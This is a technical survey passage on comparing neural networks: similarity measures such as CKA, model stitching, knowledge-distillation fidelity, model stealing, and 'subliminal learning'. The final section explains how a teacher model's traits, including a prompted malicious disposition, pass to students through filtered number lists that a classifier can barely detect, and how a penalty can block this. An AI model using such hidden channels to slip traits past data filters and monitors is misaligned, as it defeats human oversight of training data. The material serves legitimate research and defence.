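In F, the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) activate different neurons, while in G they produce identical activity. On the four XOR inputs, the CKA between F and G is only 0.04. Suppose we add copies of G's two neurons to F, multiply the copies' incoming weights and biases by ten, and set their outgoing weights to zero. F's output stays the same for every input, but its CKA with G rises above 0.999. The two networks still give different outputs at (2, 0).

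Theiss and colleagues prove that the symmetries they study affect hidden activity only by adding, duplicating or rescaling features. Networks with more neurons allow more of these changes. For 100 typical images, 4,949 neurons beyond the minimum needed to compute the function are enough to bring the correlation between the network's similarity matrix and any chosen one as close as we like to 1 or −1.

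Trained networks may use much less of this freedom. Among ReLU networks that compute the same function, those with the smallest sum of squared weights have no silent features, and under certain conditions they all have the same similarity matrix. Weight decay favors such networks, but it wouldn't make F and G alike, because they compute different functions.

### When equal outputs determine the representation

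The silent neurons in F are possible because the output layer doesn't use them. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, study output layers that use every direction of the activity they receive. Let h(x) and h*(x) be the activity of d neurons in the last hidden layers of two models, and let W and W* be the matrices that turn this activity into output scores. Suppose that both matrices have rank d, so that any change in the activity changes some score, and that h(x) varies in all d dimensions. If the two models give the same scores for every input in a set D, then

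h*(x) = M·h(x) for every x in D,

where M is a single invertible matrix. The reason is that someone who knows W* can work backward from the scores to the activity, which gives M = (W*ᵀW*)⁻¹W*ᵀW. If the output layers also add constants, the relation may include a constant shift, which makes it an affine map.

The theorem is compatible with the dissociation for two reasons. First, the two results measure similarity differently. A and B satisfy the theorem, with M multiplying the two coordinates by 10 and 0.1, so their representations are equivalent under any measure that ignores invertible linear maps, but CKA doesn't ignore them. Second, F and G don't meet the theorem's assumption about the output layer, because each has two hidden neurons and one output, so many patterns of activity give the same score.

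Language models usually satisfy the assumption because their vocabularies have far more tokens than their last hidden layers have dimensions. GPT-2, for instance, has about 50,000 tokens and a last hidden layer with at most a few thousand dimensions. But the theorem covers only the last hidden layer on inputs in D. Two models that match on D can have unrelated activations on other inputs.

The reverse inference, from similar representations to similar behaviour, needs a stricter definition of similarity. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) defines two representations as similar if each contains all the information about the input that the other contains. An ideal predictor could then do equally well with either one on every task whose answer depends only on the input. The paper also proves that similarity on a detailed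 task carries over to any coarser version of it, so two representations that are equally informative about an animal's breed are equally informative about its species. The converse is false, because networks that name the species equally well may have discarded different details about the breed.

This guarantee concerns what someone could extract from a representation, not what the network's own output layer computes from it. For example, negating a network's output weights reverses the sign of its outputs but leaves its representation unchanged. Someone could still train a new output layer on either network's representation to reproduce the other's answers. The guarantee also assumes a fixed distribution of inputs, so it covers new tasks but not new kinds of input.

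### Nearly equal outputs

For separately trained networks, the theorem is useful only if nearly equal outputs imply nearly equivalent representations. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that a small KL divergence between two models' probabilities does not guarantee this.

Their proof uses models that have one output vector per class and place each input's activity nearest the vector for its class. In a second model, the class vectors are shuffled and the activity moves with them. Both models rank the same class first but have different runners-up. As the vectors get longer, both models assign almost all the probability to the top class, so the different runners-up hardly affect the KL divergence between the models' outputs. In a simulation, lengthening the vectors from 3 to 18 reduced the divergence from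 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when an invertible linear map relates two representations, stayed at about 0.001.

Two image classifiers that Nielsen and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with the same design also arranged the classes differently. In one, the cluster of activity for trucks lay between those for cars and ships, and in the other it lay between those for cars and horses. Their test errors were nearly equal, but their mean canonical correlation was only 0.55. This example is weaker than the proof because the classifiers' outputs weren't close, with a KL divergence of about 1.1. The classifiers also had only two dimensions in which to arrange ten classes, and in experiments on artificial data, wider networks had more similar representations.

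A different measure of closeness does give a guarantee. In *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) compare the scores that a model computes before turning them into probabilities. If d² is the average squared distance between two models' centered scores, then

mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − d²/(mμ),

where m is the number of dimensions in the representation and μ is the variance of the first model's scores in the least variable of the m directions they occupy. With m = 50, μ = 0.2 and d² = 1, the correlation is at least 0.9. If the scores barely vary in some direction, μ is tiny and the bound becomes useless.

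A small KL divergence also limits d², but only if neither model gives any class a probability below τ. The limit is 4(ln τ)²/τ times the divergence. For τ = 0.00001 and a divergence of 0.001, the limit is about 53,000. In an experiment with seven artificial classes, students trained to match a teacher's probabilities were as accurate as the teacher, at 99.9%, but their mean canonical correlation with it was 0.58. The correlation was 0.999 for students trained to match the teacher's scores.

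### How well the measures track behavior

Researchers have also tested the measures on trained networks, since the theorems describe what is possible. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) compared 24 measures in *ReSi*, a benchmark of six tests that covers graphs, text and images. One test uses networks trained with different seeds but otherwise identically, and checks whether pairs with less similar representations also differ more in their class probabilities. Another adds artificial shortcuts to the training data and checks whether a measure groups together networks whose shortcuts were equally reliable.

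The table gives results for one architecture and data set of each kind. The first three columns are rank correlations between each measure and the difference in outputs. The last three show how well the measure recovered the shortcut groups, where 1 is perfect. Neighbor overlap measures how many of each input's nearest neighbors are the same in both representations. Procrustes distance is the difference that remains after rotating one representation to fit the other as closely as possible. Projection-weighted CCA is a version of canonical correlation that gives more weight to the directions that matter most in one of the representations.

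| Measure | Outputs, graphs | Outputs, text | Outputs, images | Shortcuts, graphs | Shortcuts, text | Shortcuts, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Neighbor overlap | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 0.38 | −0.32 | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.99 |

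No measure did well on all three types of data. Over all the tests, CKA ranked first for text, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. The high shortcut scores are also less useful for prediction than they look, because the researchers compared the networks on test inputs with randomly assigned shortcuts, where reliance on a shortcut would already show in the networks' answers.

The 100 BERT networks allow a test that uses only familiar data. Brown and colleagues took the ten that did best and the ten that did worst on sentence pairs where reused words are misleading. They stitched these networks together in all 190 combinations, without a connecting layer, and measured accuracy on ordinary examples. Joining two networks at an early layer barely reduced accuracy. When more than three-quarters of the layers came from the first network, accuracy fell sharply if the two networks came from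 different groups and hardly at all if they came from the same group. CKA also distinguished the groups in these later layers.

So ordinary examples can reveal a difference that doesn't show up in ordinary test scores. But the researchers grouped the networks by their known results on the misleading pairs and left out the 80 networks in between. They didn't try to recover the groups from the similarity scores. Even if they had, the scores wouldn't have shown which group relied on the shortcut.

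Networks can also have more similar representations and yet agree less often. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, studied ImageNet classifiers trained to resist adversarial examples. More resistant classifiers had more similar representations, according to four measures, but agreed less often on ordinary images. By three of the measures, the representations were more similar on images where the classifiers disagreed than on images where they agreed.

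The cause seems to be the output layer. When the researchers replaced each robust network's output layer with a newly trained one, the networks agreed more often, although they became less accurate. The trend in the representations also did not fully hold on two smaller image sets, where only neighbor overlap rose significantly with robustness.

Two networks can also score as highly similar when one lacks an ability the other has. *Representation biases* (2025) describes networks whose activity mostly reflects simple features, even when they also compute harder ones. A network trained only on easy tasks was more similar to networks that had learned hard tasks than those networks were to each other, but its representation didn't solve the hard tasks. CKA gives most weight to the directions in which activity varies most, so a feature that accounts for little of the variation can determine the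 answer while barely affecting the score.

Wu and colleagues compared 35 image models and found that CKA and similarity matrices separated families with different architectures and training methods much better than linear predictivity did. Linear predictivity fits an unrestricted linear map from one representation to the other. A measure that separates families well isn't necessarily good at predicting behavior, since accuracy-on-the-line, the strong correlation between accuracy in and out of distribution, holds across very different architectures.

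### How stitching can mislead

Stitching tests whether another network can use a layer's activity when it is passed through a connecting layer. Researchers usually train the connecting layer to do well on the task, and it can succeed in ways that have little to do with similarity. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) reports that this method can rate other layers as more similar to a given layer than the layer is to itself. This happens because the connecting layer produces activity unlike anything the receiving network normally gets from its own early layers.

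F and G show a milder version of the problem. A connecting layer can compute G's answer from G's two neurons and send it to one of F's neurons. The stitched network then gives the correct output for all four XOR inputs, although F and G represent them very differently. At (2, 0), the stitched network gives 0, as G does, while F gives 2.

The paper recommends direct matching, which trains the connecting layer to reproduce the receiving network's usual activity. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) objects that direct matching can be too strict, because it penalizes differences that the later layers ignore. That paper proposes matching the activity in all layers after the join, up to the last one before the output.

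The result of stitching also depends on its direction. Almudévar and Ortega note that a layer's input can always be stitched to its output, since the layer itself is a perfect connection, but the reverse fails if the layer discards information. They therefore stitch both ways and keep the lower score. If A-to-B stitching preserves 95% of B's accuracy and B-to-A stitching preserves 60% of A's, the similarity is 0.6. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) shows that kernel alignment can bound the error of a stitched network.

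### Which measure supports which inference

A low CKA is poor evidence that two networks give different outputs, but it can indicate that they will respond differently to further training. The same small training step changes the two functions by different amounts, as with relu(x) and 2·relu(x/2). In the first coordinate, the step changes B's function about 50 times as much as A's. A measure that is invariant to all invertible linear maps would not detect this difference.

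Such a measure is better for deciding whether a probe trained on one model will work on another. If an affine map relates two representations, a linear probe that works on one can be adjusted to work on the other. Lee and Kondor used a related method to transfer safety monitors from the language model Qwen-7B to Mistral-7B without labeled examples for Mistral. This requires only that both models represent what the monitor detects, so they don't have to behave alike.

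Successful stitching in both directions with a simple connecting layer is evidence that two networks hold the same usable information for a task on the inputs tested. Comparing the networks' answers directly is an easier and more reliable way to find out whether they give the same answers on those inputs.

None of these measures is enough to justify a prediction about new inputs without further evidence. For example, image classifiers' accuracy on familiar styles predicted their accuracy on an unfamiliar style better than CKA did. A more promising use is to sort many retrained copies of a network into groups, as the BERT results suggest, and test a few copies from each group on unfamiliar inputs. An engineer with 100 copies could then run far fewer tests, provided that the copies in each group behave alike.

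## Whether a student trained to copy a network ends up equivalent to it

Most of the networks compared so far were trained separately, so nothing forced their outputs to match. Distillation is the most direct attempt to produce an equivalent network, because it trains a student on a teacher's outputs. Students are usually about as accurate as the teacher, and sometimes more so, but their answers still differ from the teacher's on a tenth or more of ordinary inputs.

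### The distillation loss

Suppose that, for some input, the teacher gives the classes scores of t₁, t₂, … and the student gives them scores of s₁, s₂, … A temperature τ controls how sharply the scores translate into probabilities:

pⱼ = e^(tⱼ/τ) / Σₖ e^(tₖ/τ), qⱼ = e^(sⱼ/τ) / Σₖ e^(sₖ/τ).

The student then learns to minimize

L = α·(−log of its ordinary probability for the correct label) + (1 − α)·(−τ² Σⱼ pⱼ log qⱼ).

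The term weighted by α is the ordinary training loss on labels. The other term is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. With α = 0, the student learns only from the teacher. The factor τ² keeps training steps about the same size at different temperatures.

For example, a teacher might score a photograph 10 for "cat", 6 for "dog" and 2 for "truck". At τ = 1 the probabilities are 98.2%, 1.8% and 0.03%, almost the same as the plain label "cat". At τ = 4 they are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%, so the student also learns to give "dog" a higher probability than "truck" for this photograph.

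### Why soft outputs carry more than labels

Each score from the teacher gives an equation that its weights must satisfy, while each label gives only an inequality. For example, a teacher might compute 2x₁ − x₂ and answer "yes" if the result is positive. Its scores at (1, 0) and (0, 1) are 2 and −1, which are its two weights, so they determine every other output. The labels at those points, "yes" and "no", show only that the first weight is positive and the second is not. A student with weights 1 and −3 would fit both labels but answer "no" at (1, 1), where the teacher answers "yes".

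Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, tested this with random labels, which a network can only memorize. A linear teacher with 1,600 weights memorized about 2,000 examples, and a student was trained on the teacher's scores for 80% of them. Those scores gave slightly more equations than unknown weights, and the student correctly predicted at least 99% of the remaining labels, which it had never seen.

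They calculated this student's weights directly, so training could not go wrong. ReLU students trained by gradient descent reached two kinds of solution. Some memorized the soft outputs they were shown and did somewhat better than chance on the rest. With enough outputs, others suddenly jumped to 100% accuracy on both sets, because they had recovered the teacher's function. In another test, the teacher was a GPT-2 language model that had memorized random codes for 6,000 sequences. A student trained on 80% of the sequences got 65% of the others right, compared with 0.1% by chance. No GPT-2 student recovered the teacher completely.

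### Accuracy and fidelity

Fidelity is how closely a student's outputs match its teacher's, and it can fall while accuracy rises. Suppose a teacher answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. Partway through training, its student repeats 75 of the correct answers and 15 of the 20 mistakes, and gets the other five right. Its accuracy is 80% and its agreement with the teacher is 90%. Later it repeats 78 of the correct answers but only eight of the mistakes, and gets the other 12 right. Its accuracy has risen to 90%, while agreement has fallen to 86%.

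A perfect copy would have exactly the teacher's accuracy, so a student can do better than its teacher only by failing to copy it. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) analyzes the difference between the two goals. If y is the true value, t the teacher's output and s the student's, then for squared errors

average (y − s)² = average (t − s)² + average (y − t)² + 2·average (y − t)(t − s).

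If the true value is 10 and the teacher outputs 12, a perfect copy has a squared error of 4. A student that outputs 11 copies the teacher less closely but has a squared error of only 1, because its output is closer to the true value.

Behrens and Zdeborová's experiments with modular addition show the same conflict in trained networks. Some teachers had memorized 30% of all sums without learning to add. At a high temperature, students given enough of these teachers' outputs reproduced sums that the teacher had memorized but the students had never seen, and did as badly as the teacher on the other 70%. At a very low temperature, where soft outputs are nearly the same as labels, students with enough data eventually learned to add.

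### The 2021 experiments

Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, measured fidelity separately from accuracy, using students trained without true labels (α = 0). Copying worked in an easy case, where the teacher was a small network trained on only 200 handwritten digits. A student with the same architecture, trained on the teacher's outputs for hundreds of thousands of images, agreed with it on over 99% of test images.

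It worked much less well for ResNet-56, a deeper network, on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. The student had the same architecture as the teacher, so it had enough capacity to match the teacher exactly. The researchers added up to 50,000 artificial images to the distillation data. The student's agreement with the teacher on test images rose but stayed below 80%, and its accuracy fell toward the teacher's. When the teacher was an average of three networks, and so more accurate than a single student, the extra images slightly raised the student's accuracy as well as its agreement with the teacher.

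The gap also appeared with other data. The table gives percentages on test data for students that each had the same architecture as a single teacher network.

| Data | Networks averaged in the teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 1 | 79.4 | 80.4 | 86.5 |
| Film reviews | 5 | 82.2 | 81.2 | 90.8 |
| ImageNet | 1 | 74.8 | 75.3 | 85.5 |
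| ImageNet | 5 | 76.7 | 75.6 | 88.4 |

Anyone who replaced the single ImageNet teacher with its student would see accuracy change by half a point and 14.5% of the answers change.

### Three explanations of the gap

A student may differ from its teacher because it has too little capacity to represent the teacher's function, or because training fails to find the right weights even though it has the capacity. It may also match the teacher on the distillation data but differ on other inputs, because that data may not determine the function elsewhere. Comparing agreement on the distillation data with agreement on new data helps to tell these explanations apart.

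| Explanation | Agreement on distillation data | Agreement on new inputs of the same kind | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little capacity | Low | Low | A larger student |
| Optimization failure | Low | Low | Starting near the teacher's weights |
| Inputs that don't pin the function down | High | Low | More inputs, or more varied ones |

The student's capacity explains little of the gap in these experiments. A student with the teacher's architecture could match the teacher perfectly by having the same weights. For teachers made of several networks, doubling the student's depth raised agreement by only two or three percentage points. Yaşar (2026), in *Student Capacity Moderates Knowledge Distillation Effectiveness*, likewise found that agreement was flat across four pairings of ResNet teachers and students on CIFAR-10.

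Stanton and colleagues found direct evidence of optimization failure in a smaller network, ResNet-20. After the usual 300 passes through the data, the student agreed with a teacher of the same architecture on only 79% of the distillation data. Agreement rose to 83% after 5,000 passes, and a different optimizer did worse. They then started students from a mixture of the teacher's final weights and random ones. Training got stuck at a poor solution when the teacher's weights made up 25% or less of the mixture, but agreement reached nearly 100% when they made up 37.5%. A matching solution therefore existed, but training from an ordinary starting point didn't reach it. Starting the student from the teacher's initial weights didn't change agreement, which was 77% on test images either way.

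"Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?" concludes that optimization is a root cause of low fidelity, but its figures suggest that the cause differs between networks. For ResNet-20, the student agreed with its teacher almost as rarely on the distillation data as on test images, as the optimization explanation predicts. The ResNet-56 student trained with 50,000 artificial images matched its teacher on 95% of the distillation data but on fewer than 80% of test images. Most of its disagreement on test images arose because the distillation inputs didn't fully determine the teacher's function.

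Adding inputs to fix one of these two problems can make the other worse. When the researchers rotated, flipped and recolored the images, agreement on the distillation data fell to as low as 60%. Yet these changes gave better agreement on test images than some others that were easier to fit.

Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, gave students up to 20 times as much data as the teacher had seen. The difference between student-teacher agreement on the distillation data and on test data shrank roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the amount of data. But both converged to a value below 100%, even when the student was larger than the teacher. More data of the same kind therefore removed only the disagreement caused by too few inputs. The researchers warn that they had not tuned the training settings for these runs, and that a student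 with a different architecture may be unable to match the teacher exactly even if it is larger.

### When better copying means better accuracy

Lanzillotta and colleagues also studied students with much less data than the teacher. For each amount of data, they trained one student on labels and another on the teacher's outputs (distillation). On CIFAR-100, distillation raised accuracy from 35% to 61% when the students had a tenth of the data, but only from 74% to 77% when they had all of it. Softening the labels without a teacher added about half a percentage point for every amount of data.

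The students that gained most from distillation also tended to agree most with the teacher, though agreement always stayed below 100%. Copying helped here because the teacher was trained on ten times as much data and was right about many inputs that the student would otherwise get wrong. The earlier finding that better copying can lower accuracy involved a teacher with the same architecture and data as the student, so copying it more closely added little except the teacher's mistakes.

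For language models, the connection is weaker. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, distilled models with up to 14 billion weights into students with 0.5 to 7 billion. Distillation raised the smallest Qwen student's average score on arithmetic problems by 10.4 points and the largest's by 0.2. On the six arithmetic tests, the rank correlations between students' gains and how often the students gave the teacher's answer ranged from −0.09 to −0.63, and only the two most negative were statistically significant. None were significant on eight tests of common sense.

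They also measured how much the wording of a student's reasoning overlapped with the teacher's, and found no reliable connection with gains either. Shared wording is a crude measure of shared reasoning, because two people can explain the same calculation in different words. The correlations also mix students of different sizes, and size strongly affected the gains. Still, the teacher's outputs clearly mattered, since one student's arithmetic score fell from 56% to 6% when the researchers added heavy random noise to those outputs.

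### What happens to the teacher's uncertainty

A student language model is often trained on a single sampled response to each prompt rather than on the teacher's full set of probabilities. Suppose a teacher would answer a question "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time. A student that memorizes one sampled answer becomes almost certain of it. Two students trained on separate samples would give opposite answers 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), although each had copied the same teacher. A student that sees many similar questions could still learn the 70–30 split from the mixture of answers.

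Cui and Pei (2026), in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, found this kind of narrowing when they distilled GPT-2 into a smaller model using biomedical questions. The students' responses to a prompt varied less than the teacher's. Small random changes to the students' starting weights also made them less like the teacher and less like each other. The narrowing did not appear in another experiment, where 20 students with the same starting weights and the same teacher responses varied very slightly more than the teacher. Simple classifiers also mostly kept their teacher's level of confidence.

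Training on five responses per prompt, with a method that gives less weight to noisier estimates, raised the correlation (R²) between the teacher's variability and the student's from 0.07 to 0.15. But a model fine-tuned without distillation also scored 0.15, and the differences between students didn't shrink.

### Whether a copy is closer than an independent network

Two accurate networks often agree even when neither was trained to copy the other, so an agreement rate of 85% between a student and its teacher may not be the result of copying. Stanton and colleagues therefore also measured how well each teacher agreed with students of a different teacher. These students often agreed with it nearly as well as its own students did.

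Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, made such comparisons across more than 4,000 models. In their main experiments, every network had the teacher's architecture and starting weights. Independent networks learned from the labels, with the data in a different order. Distilled networks were trained with up to 90% of the loss based on the teacher's outputs. As a further control, some networks learned from a "blank" teacher that gave every class the same probability. The table shows the percentage of test inputs on which each kind of network disagreed with one teacher.

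| Data | Independent | Blank teacher, best setting | Distilled, 90% weight on teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 4.5 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 15.3 | 19.0 | 15.1 |
| TinyImageNet, teacher trained on altered images | 19.6 | 19.5 | 13.6 |
| Spoken commands | 14.4 | 12.5 | 11.4 |

Distillation brought the students only slightly closer to the ordinary TinyImageNet teacher than independent training did. For spoken commands, distillation reduced disagreement by three points, but a blank teacher, which contains no information, reduced it by almost two. The blank teacher did this by making the networks more accurate, and in all four cases the most accurate network was trained with a blank teacher.

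Copying worked better with the teacher trained on altered images. The ordinary teacher had fitted 99.98% of its training labels with great confidence, so its outputs on those images gave a student almost no information beyond the labels. The other teacher fitted only 84% of its training labels, and its outputs revealed more of its own function. This fits the explanation that ordinary distillation data often fail to determine the teacher's function.

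Where students became more like their teacher, they mainly picked up its mistakes. For the teacher trained on altered images, distillation raised agreement by about 12 points on the images the teacher got wrong, and by much less on those it got right. The researchers regard this as a safety concern. Part of the difference is expected, because agreement had more room to rise on the mistakes. It follows from the figures that an independent network already agreed with this teacher on at least 85% of the images the teacher got right, but on at most 73% of the others.

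### Copies made without the owner's help

Someone who can only send inputs to a model and record its answers can still train a copy, called a stolen model. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji, 2026) examines whether high agreement makes such a copy interchangeable with the original. The researchers used dropout to produce thousands of slightly different versions of each copy and checked how much these versions conflicted. They did not compare the copies with independently trained networks.

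For a classifier that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, the versions agreed with the original on about 96% of images, and no single version disagreed with it on more than about 4% (the discrepancy). But for 30% to 74% of images (the ambiguity), at least one version disagreed with the original, depending on how many neurons were switched off. For a BERT model that judges the sentiment of financial news, agreement stayed above 92% while ambiguity rose from 14% to 87%. On census data, the versions also differed in how evenly they treated racial groups.

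Ambiguity is bound to be high with so many versions. If each of 5,000 versions changed a random 0.1% of answers, at least one would give a conflicting answer on more than 99% of inputs. The versions were also all made by disturbing one copy, so they don't show how much separately made copies would differ. The result still shows that many nearly equivalent copies are possible.

### What this means for matching behavior

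These failures don't refute the extensional view, since comparing outputs is enough to reveal them. Behrens and Zdeborová's linear students support using the view in practice, because a finite list of outputs was enough to predict all the others. But this worked only because teacher and student were both linear, which the outputs alone don't establish.

The results are harder to reconcile with the idea that training a network to match another's behavior makes the two interchangeable. Even a high agreement rate is poor evidence of a successful copy unless an independent network of similar accuracy agrees with the original less often. Most of these measurements also used inputs similar to the students' training data, and agreement on such inputs may not extend to new tasks. Yang and Park's student networks, for example, copied a good network's outputs without gaining its ability to generalize.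 Some teachers also pass on traits to students through data with no evident connection to those traits.

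## Whether hidden traits pass between networks through unrelated data

Training a student network to copy a teacher's outputs on a narrow set of inputs can also change the student's behavior on unrelated inputs. For example, a student trained on lists of numbers from a teacher with a preference for owls might pick up that preference. Cloud, Le and colleagues named this effect subliminal learning in a 2025 preprint, which *Nature* published in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

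### The basic experiment

The standard procedure has five steps:

1. Give a language model a trait. The usual way is a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message) that tells it to love owls. This model is the teacher.
2. Have the teacher do an unrelated task, such as continuing a list of numbers, writing code or reasoning through a problem.
3. Discard every answer with a visible trace of the trait. For number lists, this means discarding anything except correctly formatted numbers.
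4. Fine-tune a student on the remaining answers. The student starts from the same model as the teacher but never receives the owl prompt.
5. Ask the student for its favorite animal, and compare it with a control student trained on numbers from a teacher without the trait.

In Cloud and colleagues' best-known test, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano named the owl 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time after. Training on numbers from a teacher without the prompt had little effect.

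Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 4B and Ministral 8B, and tested preferences for actors and politicians as well as animals. The effects were largest in Qwen, where the control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of answers and a student whose teacher was prompted to favor Trump named him in about 78%. Gemma showed a smaller effect and Ministral almost none. Qwen students trained on number lists from teachers prompted to favor elephants, dogs or tigers named that animal less often than the control did.

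A simple classifier could barely distinguish number lists written by a teacher with a preference for pandas from control lists. Its AUROC was 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing.

The change can affect outputs very different from the training data. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) used a student trained on numbers to process the text prompts for an image generator. The generator then drew the student's preferred animal more often, although preferences for colors and styles did not transfer.

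### Reading digits without seeing any

Cloud and colleagues also produced the effect in a small image classifier, where it is easier to study. The network has ten outputs for the ten digits and three extra outputs that stand for no digit. The teacher learns to classify handwritten digits using only the ten digit outputs. The student starts from the same initial weights as the teacher and learns to copy only the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise.

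In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) ran this experiment with 100 seeds. The students had never trained on a digit or a label, but they classified 55.3% of test digits correctly on average, compared with 10% for guessing. Individual seeds ranged from 26% to 76%.

The researchers then repeated the training, but removed the part of any training step that would have reduced the student's error on digits. Accuracy fell to 10.1%, so these students, unlike the first group, could not read digits. They still copied their teachers' three extra outputs on noise about as well as the first group did.

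### The theorem

Cloud and colleagues prove a result that helps explain this. Suppose the student has weights θ₀, and the teacher has taken one small gradient step d from the same weights, to θ₀ + d. For any input u, let J be the matrix that gives the effect of each weight on each output. The teacher's outputs at u then differ from the student's by about Jd. If the student takes a small step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by ηJᵀJd. Multiplying this change by the teacher's step gives

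d · (ηJᵀJd) = η‖Jd‖² ≥ 0.

The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's, whatever u is. Since the teacher's step reduced its error on its own task, the student's step cannot increase the error on that task, provided both steps are small enough. *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes the theorem as showing that the student necessarily moves toward the teacher. This is slightly too strong, because the product is zero if the teacher's step did not change its outputs at u.

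A network with one linear layer and two weights shows how a trait can pass through unrelated data. The teacher and student both compute w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and start with weights (1, 1). The teacher takes one step to raise its output at x = (2, 1), which changes its weights to (1.2, 1.1) and its output at x from 3 to 3.5. The student trains only on u = (1, −1), where the teacher outputs 0.1 and the student outputs 0. A step that closes this gap changes the student's weights to (1.05, 0.95). This raises the student's output at x from 3 to 3.05, although the student did not train on x.

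Now suppose a second student starts with weights (1, 0) and learns from the same example.

| Network | Final weights | Output at u | Output at x, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | (1.2, 1.1) | 0.1 | 3 → 3.5 |
| Student with the teacher's start | (1.05, 0.95) | 0.1 | 3 → 3.05 |
| Student with another start | (0.55, 0.45) | 0.1 | 2 → 1.55 |

All three networks give the same output at u, but the second student's output at x has moved away from the teacher's. Its weights still got closer to the teacher's, as they always do after a small enough step in a one-layer linear network. In deeper networks with different starting weights, even a small step can fail to bring the weights closer.

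The guarantee covers only the task on which the teacher trained, so a student that starts with the same weights as the teacher can still move away from it on some inputs. At (0, 1), for example, the teacher's output rose from 1 to 1.1, while the first student's fell to 0.95.

### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem gives no minimum size for the effect, and it covers only a single small step, while real training takes thousands. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) extend the analysis to many steps in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*. They find that a helpful component persists, but changes in the weights and the influence of other training examples break the exact guarantee. Kitkana and Arora found that the student's update in the digit experiment pointed at least slightly toward better digit reading on 78% of steps, but the average cosine between the two directions was only 0.0075, so they were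 almost perpendicular. This weak alignment was enough to improve the student's digit reading because it continued throughout training.

The usual language-model experiment also differs from the theorem's setting. The teacher and student start with identical weights and differ only in the teacher's system prompt, so the teacher hasn't taken a gradient step. The student learns from filtered samples of text rather than from the teacher's full outputs. The theorem makes transfer between language models less surprising but doesn't prove that it will happen.

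### How numbers can carry a preference

An early explanation was that some numbers are entangled with some words, so that making "owl" more likely also makes certain numbers more likely. In *Towards understanding subliminal learning*, Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2026) found that transfer continued when students trained only on tokens without this link. They traced the transfer to divergence tokens, the rare positions where teachers with different preferences would write different numbers. When they excluded these positions from training, the transfer disappeared.

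This locates the signal but doesn't explain how a few unusual numbers make a student prefer owls. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the owl prompt acts mainly by adding a fixed pattern, called a steering vector, to the model's internal activity. The vector makes the model talk about owls and slightly changes which numbers it writes, in a way specific to its weights. A student with the same weights can reproduce those numbers by learning a similar vector, which also makes it prefer owls.

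Blank and colleagues tested this with causal interventions. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote numbers, its students acquired almost none of the preference. When they undid the corresponding change in a trained student, more than half of the preference disappeared.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that adding random noise to a model's weights, and using the noisy version as both teacher and student, made transfer considerably stronger. The noise creates more accidental links between unrelated outputs, and the teacher and student share these links.

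Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, describe how the change builds up. For each number list, they measure a preference gap, which is how much more probable the list is under the owl prompt than under neutral prompts:

G = log P(list | owl prompt) − average of log P(list | neutral prompt).

The average gap over lists that the teacher wrote under the owl prompt is a KL divergence, so it can't be negative. Training on lists with positive gaps tends to push the student along a "trait direction", and these pushes add up if they outweigh the noise.

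A single example's gap was a poor predictor of the movement it caused in one step, with a correlation of only 0.05 to 0.27. When the researchers sorted examples into ten groups by gap and trained a student on each group, the correlation between gap and movement after 200 steps was 0.77 to 0.85. Some of this increase comes from averaging over many examples, which reduces noise.

Liu and colleagues provide stronger evidence from an intervention that penalized moving too far along the trait direction during training. Before training, Qwen named the owl 1.1% of the time. Ordinary training on the owl teacher's numbers raised this to 30.7%, with large differences between runs, while training with the penalty gave 1.7%. Accuracy on the number task differed by less than a tenth of a percentage point. When the teacher was prompted to be malicious, the penalty similarly reduced malicious answers from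 29.5% to 6.4%.

### Disagreements about training methods

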